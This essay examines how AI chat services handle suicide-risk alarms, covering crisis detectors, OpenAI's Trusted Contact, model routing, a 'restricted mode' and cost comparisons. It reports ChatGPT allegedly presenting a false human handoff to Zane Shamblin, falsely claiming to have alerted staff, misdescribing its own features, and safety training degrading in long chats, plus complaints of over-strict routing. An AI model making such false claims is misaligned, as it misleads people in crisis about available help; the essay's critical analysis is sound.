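A handoff is easiest when the service already knows the person and employs someone to respond. Cerebral, an American company that provides mental health care online, has a team of crisis specialists. Its patients can also message their clinicians about matters such as medication and missed appointments, so a message about suicide may arrive among thousands of routine ones. Swaminathan and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cerebral, built a detector to get such messages to the specialists sooner.

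The detector first keeps only messages that contain at least one of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. A simple statistical model then uses the words in each remaining message to estimate the probability that it describes a crisis. Every ten minutes the software scores the newest messages and posts the worrying ones in the team's Slack channel, with a link to the patient's record. A specialist reads each one and marks whether the alarm was right.

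To choose the threshold, the researchers asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one real crisis. The group settled on 20, so a missed crisis counts as 20 times as bad as an unnecessary review. If *p* is the probability that a message is a crisis, the expected loss is 20*p* from ignoring it and 1 − *p* from reviewing it. Reviewing is better when 20*p* is larger than 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The model's probabilities were not perfectly calibrated, and the threshold in use was lower, at 1%.

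In October 2022 the detector screened 102,471 messages from 32,803 patients. About 0.55% were potential crises, a category that also included domestic violence, thoughts of killing someone else and ambiguous messages such as "I need help". The detector caught 97.5% of them, and 66% of its alarms were correct. On ChatGPT, where signs of suicidal thoughts are about a tenth as common, most alarms from the same detector would be false.

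The median time between a patient sending a flagged message and a specialist triaging it was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. Before the detector, the average response time was more than nine hours. Staff caused hardly any of this delay, since they usually dealt with an alarm within a minute of its appearance. A company could shorten the wait further by scoring messages as they arrive.

In the study, "triage" meant that a specialist had read the message and labelled it. The study did not measure when anyone reached the patient or whether the patient did better. The researchers also assumed that a message was safe if neither the detector nor Cerebral's staff had reported it, so the true sensitivity may be lower than reported. But the study shows that people can review alarms within minutes when it is their job and the alarms are few enough.

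Clinical trials of therapy chatbots also have staff in the background. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 104 of them were in the control group, so 106 could use the chatbot. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling 911 or a crisis line.

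Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, about once for every seven people with access, though some people may have needed help more than once. They also corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate replies, including medical advice. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group than in the control group, but this result reflects the combined work of the chatbot and its supervisors. Without the staff, those 13 replies would have gone uncorrected, and users would have had only the button to get help.

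Staff in two other pilots had less to respond to. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports that 8% of participants set off an alarm. Staff reviewed every alarm within two hours, and none met the criteria for contacting the person. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a chatbot that let therapists follow students' conversations live, but no alerts came up during the study. Both pilots suggest that supervision is manageable with a small group, but they provide little evidence about handling a crisis, because neither group seems to have had one.

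### Trusted Contact, step by step

A general-purpose assistant has no care team for its users, so OpenAI asks them to choose someone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature on 7 May 2026. Together with a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, it sets out what happens:

1. **Opting in.** The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives an email address and, ideally, a phone number.
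2. **Acceptance.** That person receives an invitation that explains the role, and has one week to accept. The feature stays off until they do.
3. **Alarm.** OpenAI's automated systems detect that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. **Notice to the user.** ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages them to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
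5. **Human review.** A small team of specially trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. **Alert.** If the reviewers find that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

The alert states only that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be a serious concern, and asks the contact to check in. It doesn't include any of the conversation. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the contact to ask plainly about suicide, listen without rushing to solve the problem, and call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger. If the contact can't reach the person, they should try another way to get through or try another friend. This is close to what a crisis counsellor would do, but the contact may be reading the advice for the first time while hurrying to help.

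According to OpenAI, a conversation goes to these reviewers only after the user has received the notice, so no user finds out afterwards that a stranger read their chat and messaged their contact. The review also protects the novelist, whose contact would otherwise get a frightening message about a fictional character. But the reviewers see far more than the contact does, and a user who is comfortable with a friend receiving two sentences may be much less comfortable with an OpenAI reviewer reading what they wrote.

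Suppose the student set up Trusted Contact last term and named their mother. The monitor fires at 2:10 a.m., and ChatGPT suggests texting her. If the student doesn't, a reviewer may confirm the concern by 3:10, and an alert then goes to her phone while she is probably asleep. During that hour, the student's safety depends mostly on how the assistant replies. OpenAI warns that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that users should not rely on it alone. It seems better suited to a danger that builds over days than to one that peaks in a single night.

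The feature works only with personal accounts, so anyone who uses ChatGPT through a university's Edu workspace, including students, can't use it.

The feature extends ChatGPT's earlier parental controls, which let a parent link their account to a teenager's and receive an alert when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. When OpenAI announced the controls, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) doubted that many teenagers would agree to link their accounts. Kate O'Loughlin, who runs a company that makes digital media for children, complained to Axios that platforms tend to leave all the monitoring to parents. Unlike an adult, a linked teenager can't choose who receives the alert. This is a drawback for a teenager whose distress is about their parents, or who has told ChatGPT something their parents don't know.

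### A feature that users have to find

For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked for Trusted Contact as an ordinary user would. ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature to Chatterjee, her editor, or several other users they asked. The sign-up process didn't mention it either when a colleague opened a new account. When Chatterjee asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it said she might be thinking of another app, and corrected itself only after she insisted.

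OpenAI said the feature did not yet work in voice mode. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone seems to be struggling with suicidal thoughts. That is a poor time to start, because the student would have to find the setting, choose someone and wait for that person to accept, perhaps until the next morning. Wilcox would prefer ChatGPT to offer the feature to every user before any emergency, as a doctor's office asks new patients for an emergency contact.

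People who have lived with suicidal thoughts also want to plan ahead. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who heads the suicide prevention charity Now Matters Now, ran focus groups with members of its peer support groups, who liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside tried the setup and found it fairly simple, but thought it would be harder for someone who was very upset.

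These people already knew how much talking to somebody can help. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never spoken of their suicidal thoughts may be more reluctant. They often believe that others would be better off without them, which is nearly what the student wrote. Someone who believes this is unlikely to name a person to be woken at three in the morning for them. A therapist would work through that belief with them before asking for a name, and Lockman doubts that a chatbot can.

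Wilcox had also told NPR a month earlier that a user can get around the feature by opening another account without naming a contact, and that an unaccepted invitation could add to the user's distress. OpenAI reports "good adoption" but has not given NPR any figures, so it is unclear whether the alerts reach many of the people who need them.

### How many reviewers it would take

Trusted Contact covers only people who set it up. Suppose OpenAI wanted a person to review the conversations of everyone who shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 1.8 million people a week (0.15% of 1.2 billion users). At ten minutes each:

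1,800,000 × 10 minutes = 18,000,000 minutes = 300,000 hours a week

300,000 hours ÷ 40 hours per reviewer = 7,500 full-time reviewers

This is a rough estimate, and most of its assumptions lower the number of reviewers needed. It assumes that the rough figure of 1.8 million is right, that each person needs one review a week, that reviewers read for all 40 hours, that the work arrives evenly around the clock, and that the monitor finds everyone at risk and nobody else. If only 66% of the alarms were true, as at Cerebral, the company would need about 11,400 reviewers. If reviewers could read for only 25 hours a week and spent the rest on training, breaks and difficult cases, the company would need 12,000 even with a perfect monitor.

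Reading a conversation is also much quicker than joining one. If a trained counsellor took over and spent 40 minutes with each person, the company would need 30,000 counsellors. It could not simply pass the work to existing crisis lines. From its launch to March 2026, 988 received about 120,000 contacts a week on average, a fifteenth of the 1.8 million. It serves only the United States, while ChatGPT has users all over the world, but many other countries have far less capacity.

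A company can reduce the load by sending reviewers only the most serious alarms and by limiting review to users who have agreed to it. If 5% of the 1.8 million had a trusted contact, reviewing their conversations would take about 375 people. The one-hour target would raise that number, because the company would need enough staff for the busiest hour of the night in every language it supports.

### When nobody is coming

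An assistant can also say it is handing the user over to a person when it isn't. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died by suicide in July 2025 after a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted more than four hours. His parents sued OpenAI that November. According to the summary of their complaint in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT presented a false "handoff to a human" and then carried on the conversation itself.

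Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera (2025), who reviewed parts of the chats for CNN, found two such messages. In early July, after Shamblin wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here", and described that person as trained to support him. When he asked whether it could really do that, it said that it couldn't and that the message came up automatically when things got heavy. On the night he died, it told him again that a human would take over. According to the lawsuit, the crisis line number first appeared that night only after this message, when Shamblin repeated his goodbye.

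OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and told CNN that it was reviewing the filings. It also said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to respond better to distress and guide people toward real-world support. The lawsuit is now part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, according to *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family.

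It is not clear where the message came from. It may have been a fixed text written for a service with human staff, as ChatGPT's explanation that it was automatic would suggest. The model could also have invented the message, since its training data includes many customer-service chats in which a person does take over, and it could have invented the explanation too. Language models are unreliable about the software around them. In Shamblin's case ChatGPT described a feature it did not have, and in NPR's test it denied having one that did exist.

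Daily Citizen quotes a similar allegation from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which also represents the Shamblins. After coming out of a delusion that he blamed on ChatGPT, another user, Allan Brooks, told the chatbot to report its own behaviour to OpenAI's safety team. The chatbot allegedly replied that it had alerted employees, which it had no way of doing.

A false handoff can be worse than an honest refusal. Someone who believes a counsellor is about to join has a reason to wait instead of calling 988. Once they learn nobody is coming, they have less reason to believe the next offer, even if it is real. By the last night, ChatGPT had already told Shamblin that the handoff message was automatic. An assistant should therefore say a person is joining only after someone has accepted the conversation. Until then, it can tell the student, "I can't bring anyone into this chat, but I can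 stay here while you text 988."

A real channel to the company does little good if nobody answers it. In May 2026 Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, sued OpenAI over psychological harm he attributes to ChatGPT. According to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*, he alleges that the company did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025.

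### Should a chatbot have to tell someone?

The Shamblins want a court to make OpenAI notify emergency contacts whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and end any conversation about suicide or self-harm. The death of Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old who confided only in ChatGPT, is perhaps the strongest argument for notifying someone. Her parents have not sued, but her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, asked in an op-ed whether ChatGPT should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have intervened. Crisis Now asked her about that question in an interview.

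Rottenberg had given ChatGPT a popular prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Her conversations with it, which Reiley shared with NPR, run to nearly 1,800 pages. When Rottenberg disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988. It twice refused to write a note to her parents and then wrote one when she asked a third time.

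She was living with her parents during her last months. They had found her a therapist and doctors, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression. An alert would have reached people who were nearby, willing to help and unaware of how much danger she was in. Reiley also believes that the chatbot made it easier for her daughter to hide that danger. Without the chatbot, she thinks, more would have come out in conversations with her best friend, her therapist or her parents.

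Nobody can know whether an alert would have saved her. An alert rule would also apply to many people whose families are different from hers. Some live with a parent or partner who is the cause of their distress, and an alert could put them in more danger. Others have told the chatbot things they have a right to keep private, such as their sexuality or a pregnancy, and even an alert with no details leads people to ask questions. Trusted Contact avoids part of the problem because the user picks the recipient and can remove them at any time.

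The other objection is that some people would learn not to mention suicidal thoughts if every chatbot had to report them. The monitor would then miss those thoughts, and the assistant could not encourage these people to call a friend. Some people already avoid crisis lines for fear of a police visit, as the Koko trial found.

Much of this dispute depends on what people would do if they could not confide in a chatbot privately. If they would tell a friend or a therapist instead, as Reiley believes of her daughter, a reporting rule does little harm even when it drives them away from the chatbot, but if they would tell nobody, it removes the only place where they speak openly. Both kinds of people surely exist, but no study has measured how common each is. Ajmani and colleagues found a fear of judgement among chatbot users, which suggests that some would otherwise have told nobody.

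Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist, and ChatGPT never explored why. Whiteside, who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, suggested that without any alert, the chatbot could have told her that many people have felt the same shame and found someone they could trust, and then helped her work out what to say. This leaves the decision to the user, and a false alarm does little harm. It may not be enough for someone who has firmly decided to tell no one.

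The evidence supports voluntary alerts to a contact the user has chosen more than it supports a universal duty to report. Companies could ask every adult to choose a contact when they sign up, explain exactly what would lead to an alert, and let them decline. This would have given Rottenberg an easy chance to name someone while she was well. It would also damage users' trust far less than alerting relatives they never chose.

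China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed a stricter approach in December 2025. Its draft measures on human-like interactive AI services cover products that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. If a user explicitly threatens suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Companies would also have to collect those contact details from children and older people at registration. The final measures may differ.

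Collecting the details at registration solves the problem NPR found, since users don't have to discover the feature in a menu. But the draft makes the alert compulsory once the user has been explicit, so both the privacy and the trust objections apply. The word "explicitly" also leaves a gap, because the student has written that everyone would be better off without them and asked for a goodbye letter, but has not yet said that they intend to die. Unless the assistant asked whether they did, a company could reasonably decide that the duty had not begun.

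## Carrying on in a restricted mode

The student has only the assistant to talk to until somebody arrives, and on many nights nobody will. In restricted mode, the assistant keeps replying but does less than usual. Engineers call this *graceful degradation*. They design a system to keep its vital functions after a fault and drop less important ones. For instance, a car that detects an engine fault may limit its speed and power so that the driver can still reach a garage.

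The comparison is loose because the assistant isn't damaged. It could write a goodbye letter as fluently after the alarm as before, but the letter could now do much more harm. Engineers decide which functions are vital long before anything breaks, and a chat company needs to do the same because the assistant has only seconds to reply once the monitor fires.

### What the assistant gives up and what it keeps

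After the alarm, the assistant gives up:

- dangerous information, including facts it would give anyone on an ordinary day
- role-play, whether as a character in a story, a lover or a therapist
- farewell letters, which it will not draft, edit or translate
- flattery, and agreement for the sake of being agreeable

Role-play is on the list because a character can say things the assistant would not, and because a user may trust an invented therapist as if it were a real one. Agreeing too easily is usually only irritating, but it is dangerous when the user has written that everyone would be better off without them.

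The assistant keeps listening, which in a chat means responding to what the person has written. It asks directly about suicide and steers the person toward someone who can be with them. It also keeps *grounding* the person. If they are overwhelmed, it turns their attention to something immediate, such as their breathing. If they are losing touch with reality, it calmly contradicts a dangerous belief. In August 2025 OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and believes they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have missed the danger or encouraged the belief by asking curious questions, so OpenAI planned an update so that ChatGPT would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

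The assistant should also continue to give ordinary help. If the student asks how resits work, the assistant should explain, because the failed course is part of what is wrong.

### A reply to the student

When the student asks for the goodbye letter, an assistant in restricted mode might answer:

> This course has clearly been weighing on you, and I'm glad you told me how bad it has got. Are you thinking about suicide? Have you done anything to hurt yourself today? I won't write the goodbye letter, but we can keep talking about what's behind it. You can call or text 988 any time tonight, and you can keep this chat open while you do. Is there someone close by you could wake up, maybe a flatmate? I can help you work out what to say.

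The assistant opens by mentioning the course so that the student can tell the reply isn't scripted. It thanks them for speaking up without endorsing the idea that others would be better off without them. It then uses the word "suicide" in its question, as 988's counsellors do, because the student has only hinted at it and a vague question would invite another hint. It asks about today because it can't see whether the student is injured. If the answer is yes, it should set everything else aside and urge the student to call emergency services.

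The assistant refuses only to write the letter and offers in the same sentence to keep talking, so the student is less likely to take the refusal as a personal rejection. "I won't" is also more honest than "I can't". The crisis line comes after that offer, and the student can use it without leaving the chat, so it should feel less like a way of getting rid of them. A question about one nearby person is easier to answer than one about a "support network". Not knowing how to begin may be what stops the student from knocking on a door at two in the morning, so the assistant ends by offering help with that.

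This wording follows crisis-line practice, but nobody has tested it. The novelist would get much the same reply, which would interrupt them, but far less than a locked thread would.

### Safe completion, one reply at a time

Declining the letter while helping with the rest is an example of safe completion. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training taught OpenAI's models to judge the request, and to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. Safe completion shifts attention to the answer and how much of it the model can safely give. The model chooses one of three formats:

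- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a general answer without operational detail, if the subject is restricted but not forbidden
- a refusal with a brief reason and a constructive alternative, if no part of the request is safe to fulfil

If the student asked for an email to their tutor about a resit, the assistant would write it. It would answer a question about why people become suicidal with a general explanation, and it would refuse the request for a goodbye letter but offer an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a similar aim. It keeps the refusal but steers the wording toward an explanation and something useful.

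The published evidence for safe completion is mostly about subjects other than despair. Yuan and colleagues tested it on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. More than half were about illicit wrongdoing, and the other topics they name include erotic content, hate speech and private data. In a controlled comparison, the method made answers safer when a request could have had either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe as before when the purpose was clearly malicious. These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to a person in despair, who is not trying to get around a rule.

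One part of the method would do harm in the student's case. If a user states a clear intention to hurt someone, for example by blowing up a building, then under OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing the model should disengage with a polite refusal, even if the information is general enough to be allowed. Under that rule, the model would withdraw from the student just as they confirmed they were thinking of suicide. For self-harm, OpenAI instead trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them toward help. Other companies that borrow the three formats will need to make the same exception.

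Safe completion also applies to only one reply. Suppose the student writes the letter alone, pastes it into the chat ten minutes later and asks the assistant to fix the spelling. Taken by itself, that request is harmless and would get a direct answer. To decline it, the assistant has to read it in light of the earlier disclosure. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to do this in its May 2026 update.

### Switching to another model

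OpenAI has also changed which model writes the reply. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. In OpenAI's tests, such models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick.

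OpenAI was testing the system by the end of that month, and many paying users were furious. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers". Users could not turn the routing off, and ChatGPT did not announce when it switched models. The technology site The Decoder described a user's technical review in which ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal messages, and questions about the model's own persona, to a stricter model. OpenAI had first spoken of "acute distress" but now spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", and heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* found it unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the routing.

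The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system switches models one message at a time, that each switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. Naming the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. It also relies on the model to describe the software around it correctly, which ChatGPT failed to do when NPR's reporter asked it about Trusted Contact.

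A visible label would be better, and some users later saw one. The Decoder reports that in a Reddit question session about GPT-5.1, users who had chosen an older model described replies marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini". Complaints continued despite the label, and the session drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them sharply critical. People said they had set off the router by venting about work or playing Dungeons & Dragons, and asked OpenAI to let paying customers disable it. One user accused the company of "outright denying service to paying customers who are safe and want to vent". OpenAI replied that it had "a lot of feedback to work on". The Decoder cautions that the forum attracts unusually engaged users, while most people never choose a model.

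Many of the objectors wanted to keep GPT-4o, an older model they found warmer than its successors. Part of what they missed may have been flattery, since critics had faulted a version of GPT-4o for agreeing with almost anything. A restricted mode should remove the flattery but keep the warmth, because a sudden change of voice just after a disclosure could feel like the abrupt loss of support that Tang and colleagues' participants described. The dispute over GPT-4o itself is probably over, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire the model on 13 February 2026, when by OpenAI's count 0.1% of users still chose it every day.

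The routing has changed at least twice. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that by October 2025, sensitive parts of a conversation went to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, unless the user had selected a reasoning model. Speed matters because a reasoning model can take minutes to reply, and the student would be waiting all that time after writing something very hard to say.

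Then, on 11 December, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that these users also lost the routing for distress, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI justified the change by saying that the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks. The Decoder also cites a source who said the router had reduced daily users because people dislike waiting. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and may have changed the arrangement again.

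After that December, the default model had to handle a free user's crisis by itself. This is not necessarily worse, because if the default model responds well, the student doesn't face a change of voice, and the model can still respond well when the router fails to detect the danger.

### How long the restrictions last

Switching models for one message at a time works if the aim is a more careful reply to that message. Restrictions need to last longer. If they lapse as soon as the student writes about something else, the assistant will handle the next request for the letter without them.

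A change of subject shouldn't end the restricted mode. The student may return to coursework because they feel better, or because they have decided to attempt suicide and don't want more questions, and the messages may look the same. A timer alone is no more reliable, since suicidal risk can change from minute to minute. The assistant can learn more from the student's answers, especially if they report something concrete, such as the flatmate being awake and sitting with them.

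The restrictions can also end at different times. Once the flatmate is there, the assistant can stop asking about safety, because repeated questions would become wearing, and help with the resit. It can keep declining to help with the letter and withholding dangerous information for several days, which hardly affects a student who no longer wants either.

For the novelist, several days without the letter would be a serious loss. If they explain that it is for a chapter, and 40 earlier turns about the book support this, the assistant should lift the restrictions at once. It has less reason to do so if the novelist first mentions the book just after the refusal. In that case, it could help with the rest of the chapter and leave the letter to the novelist.

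An assistant can also leave restricted mode without anyone deciding to end it. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations and said that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as the exchange grows. OpenAI did not explain why in the announcement. One plausible reason is that a long run of compliant answers outweighs the training, as may have happened when ChatGPT granted Sophie Rottenberg's third request for a note.

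A restricted mode that relies on one instruction, added when the monitor fires, may weaken in the same way. If the monitor fires at the fifteenth message, that instruction is 65 messages back by the eightieth. A more reliable design would record the mode in ordinary software outside the model and add the protocol again before every reply. If the model still wrote a letter, a separate classifier could block it.

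The restricted mode should also carry over into new chats for a while, or the student could escape it with one click. OpenAI's safety summaries serve this purpose in ChatGPT, but any such record creates privacy risks. Ajmani and colleagues point out that helping someone through a crisis may require a company to collect more personal information, and keep it longer, than refusing them would. In some countries, people can be prosecuted for suicide-related acts, and even in the United States, a leaked disclosure could affect someone's job or benefits. Ajmani and colleagues want companies to collect as little as possible, never train models on crisis conversations, and let users control what is kept and deleted.

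Users with full control over deletion can erase the restrictions along with the record, so the assistant's caution may not last. A note that users can't delete but that expires automatically after a few days seems a fair compromise. It limits their control slightly and briefly, and once it expires it can no longer leak.

The assistant should probably tell the student that it has changed, because the student will notice the refusals anyway, and the reaction to OpenAI's router suggests that people resent a hidden change more once they discover it. A notice might still feel like surveillance, and it could teach someone which words to avoid. The assistant can describe the effect without revealing the threshold, for example: "Because of what you told me tonight, there are a few things I won't help with for now. We can still talk about any of it." This should come after the question about suicide,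 since a notice about rules is a poor first response to despair.

### Making someone readier to reach a person

In restricted mode, the assistant also needs an aim beyond avoiding harmful text. Otherwise, it could talk with the student until morning without making them any safer. Ajmani and colleagues propose aiming for responsible replies, which they define as replies that make the person more prepared to take a positive step supported by evidence, while calming any intention to do something harmful.

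The definition draws on their survey and interviews. They recruited the 53 survey respondents in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an American charity. Each respondent described their most memorable experience of using a chatbot in a crisis, including what triggered the crisis, why they chose a chatbot, what they asked for and what they did next. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT. The most common trigger was trouble with another person (40%), followed by a worsening mental health condition (28%) and feeling overwhelmed by life in general (25%). The only person one respondent could turn to was her boyfriend, who was the source of the problem.

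A third of respondents said they had feared judgement, nearly as many had no professional or friend available at the time, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. They most often used the chatbot to vent (44%), while others wanted advice (19%) or information (11%).

Afterwards, 60% took a step of the kind that crisis research supports:

| What respondents did next | Share |
|---|---|
| Used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested | 22% |
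| Sought professional care | 20% |
| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Contacted a helpline | 0% |

Ajmani and colleagues count sleep as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, though it is not among the supported steps. The zero is striking because some chatbots had repeatedly recommended a helpline. One respondent, frustrated at hearing little else, went to bed. Another, who could reach nobody that night, described the chatbot as "a life-saving bridge" and phoned their therapist in the morning.

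Interviews with six clinicians and ten advocates for particular communities helped to explain why people who are referred to a phone line may not call it. Ajmani and colleagues interpret this with a standard model of behaviour change, in which people contemplate a step, prepare for it, and then take it. By opening the chat, the student has shown that they are contemplating help, though they may be contemplating suicide as well. A phone number is meant for someone who is ready to act. One advocate drew a comparison with her earlier work in sexual health, where she designed an online quiz for people who were not yet ready to book a test. Each question taught them something about testing and brought them closer to visiting a clinic.

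In a chat, the preparation might involve naming people who could be supportive, picking one, and practising what to say. The interviewees also suggested explaining what local services do and telling the person that many others have felt this way. Ajmani and colleagues call these exchanges *bridge conversations*. The sentences about the flatmate in the reply above begin such a conversation. A bridge conversation is too slow if the student has already hurt themselves, and Ajmani and colleagues accept that it may not suit someone who needs emergency help.

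The definition is more useful than the percentages behind it. The respondents were volunteers who remembered the experience well enough to write about it for 45 minutes, and 79% were satisfied with the chatbot. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have called a friend even without the chatbot. The researchers did not see the conversations, and people who died or became too ill to answer a survey could not take part. Since few respondents had been actively suicidal, a company should be cautious about applying the 60% to someone like the student.

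### Could support keep people away from human help?

The same table can also be read less favourably. Only 38% of respondents went on to a professional or someone they knew. An assistant that is patient, free and available at two in the morning may make talking to a flatmate seem unnecessary, and Laura Reiley believes something like this happened to her daughter. An advocate who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder told Ajmani and colleagues that human connection is worth more because it is harder. She also warned that people with this condition may seek reassurance compulsively, so a chatbot that keeps providing it can make them worse.

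Commercial pressure adds to the worry. OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for emotional reliance, built around cases its existing models handled poorly. But when the company made ChatGPT's default model more personal in May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that the changes could make people rely on it more.

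Defenders of carrying on reply that human help is often unavailable. Ajmani and colleagues cite a figure that half of American adults who need mental health services receive no treatment, and a clinician reminded them that crises also happen outside therapists' office hours. Poorer people have the least access to care, so a rule that sends everyone straight to a referral would withhold the assistant's help from those least able to find help elsewhere. People can come to depend on crisis lines too, and the lines respond to frequent callers by agreeing on limits rather than refusing to answer.

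Ajmani and colleagues still take the objection seriously. They distinguish a chatbot that leads to human support from one that replaces it, and admit that the two can be hard to tell apart. One respondent was embarrassed to rely on a chatbot but went back to it regularly, even for help getting out of bed. Possible warning signs include repeated crisis disclosures, long avoidance of other people, and using the chatbot in place of healthier ways of coping. When these appear, Ajmani and colleagues recommend gently encouraging the person to seek other support, without reducing access to the chatbot. Nobody yet has a validated measure of this kind of dependence, and a survey about one memorable conversation cannot show what happens over months.

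The objection is much weaker for a single night than for many. At 2:10 a.m., with the flatmate asleep and the letter unwritten, ending the support would not by itself bring anyone to help the student. If the student comes back on a fifth night with the same despair, the assistant should not repeat its earlier reply. It could ask whether they ever spoke to the flatmate and, if they didn't, spend the conversation on what got in the way.

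## Matching the behaviour to the risk and to the certainty of the alarm

When the monitor fires at 2:10 a.m., the company can't yet tell whether the student or the novelist is typing, so it needs a response that does reasonably well for both. The four behaviours compare as follows:

| Behaviour | Speed | What the user loses | Cost of a false alarm | Dependence on a sound assistant | Need for staff |
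|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | Immediate | The conversation, and perhaps their only listener | High | None once the chat closes | None |
| Scripted fallback | Immediate | One reply, or nothing if the message is a banner | Moderate for a replaced reply, very low for a banner | None for a replaced reply, complete for a banner | None at the company, but crisis lines need people to answer |
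| Handoff | Minutes to an hour or more | Some privacy | Low for an offer of a counsellor, high for an alert to a relative or the police | High until somebody arrives | High |
| Restricted mode | As fast as an ordinary reply | Role-play, farewell letters and other risky help | Low | Complete | None |

The choice depends on how far the company can trust the assistant, as well as on how likely the alarm is to be true.

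### A calculation with invented costs

The harm scores below are invented because nobody has measured these harms on a common scale. An "unsound" assistant would respond harmfully despite the restrictions, for example by writing the goodbye letter at the third request. The last two columns give the average harm score per alarm when 4.5% or 32% of alarms are true, the values calculated earlier for monitors with 99% and 99.9% specificity.

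| Response | Cost in a real crisis | Cost on a false alarm | Average at 4.5% | Average at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted mode, sound assistant | 20 | 1 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Restricted mode, unsound assistant | 100 | 1 | 5.5 | 32.7 |
| Script that replaces the reply | 40 | 4 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| Termination | 70 | 10 | 12.7 | 29.2 |
| Restricted mode plus an alert to a relative, sound assistant | 5 | 25 | 24.1 | 18.6 |

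If *p* is the chance that the alarm is true and *q* the chance that the assistant is unsound, the average costs of the first two options are:

restricted mode = *p*(20 + 80*q*) + (1 − *p*)

script = 40*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 4.5%, restricted mode is better than the script for every value of *q*. An unsound assistant is still dangerous, but more than 95% of the alarms are false, and on each of those the script is four times as bad as restricted mode. At *p* = 32%, more of the alarms are real, and the script is better once *q* exceeds about 0.33. If the alarm were certain, the script would be better once *q* exceeded 0.25.

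Some test results suggest what *q* might be. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports rates of serious harm of 8% to 12% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10% to 23% for GPT-5.5 in conversations with a simulated teenage girl who had suicidal thoughts. These rates fall below 0.25, which favours restricted mode, although they are not the same thing as *q*.

That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 100. If a harmful reply in a real crisis were scored at 1,000 instead, the script would be the better choice at *p* = 4.5% once *q* exceeded about 0.085. A company that makes this change should also reconsider the script's score of 40, because a person can die after an unhelpful message too.

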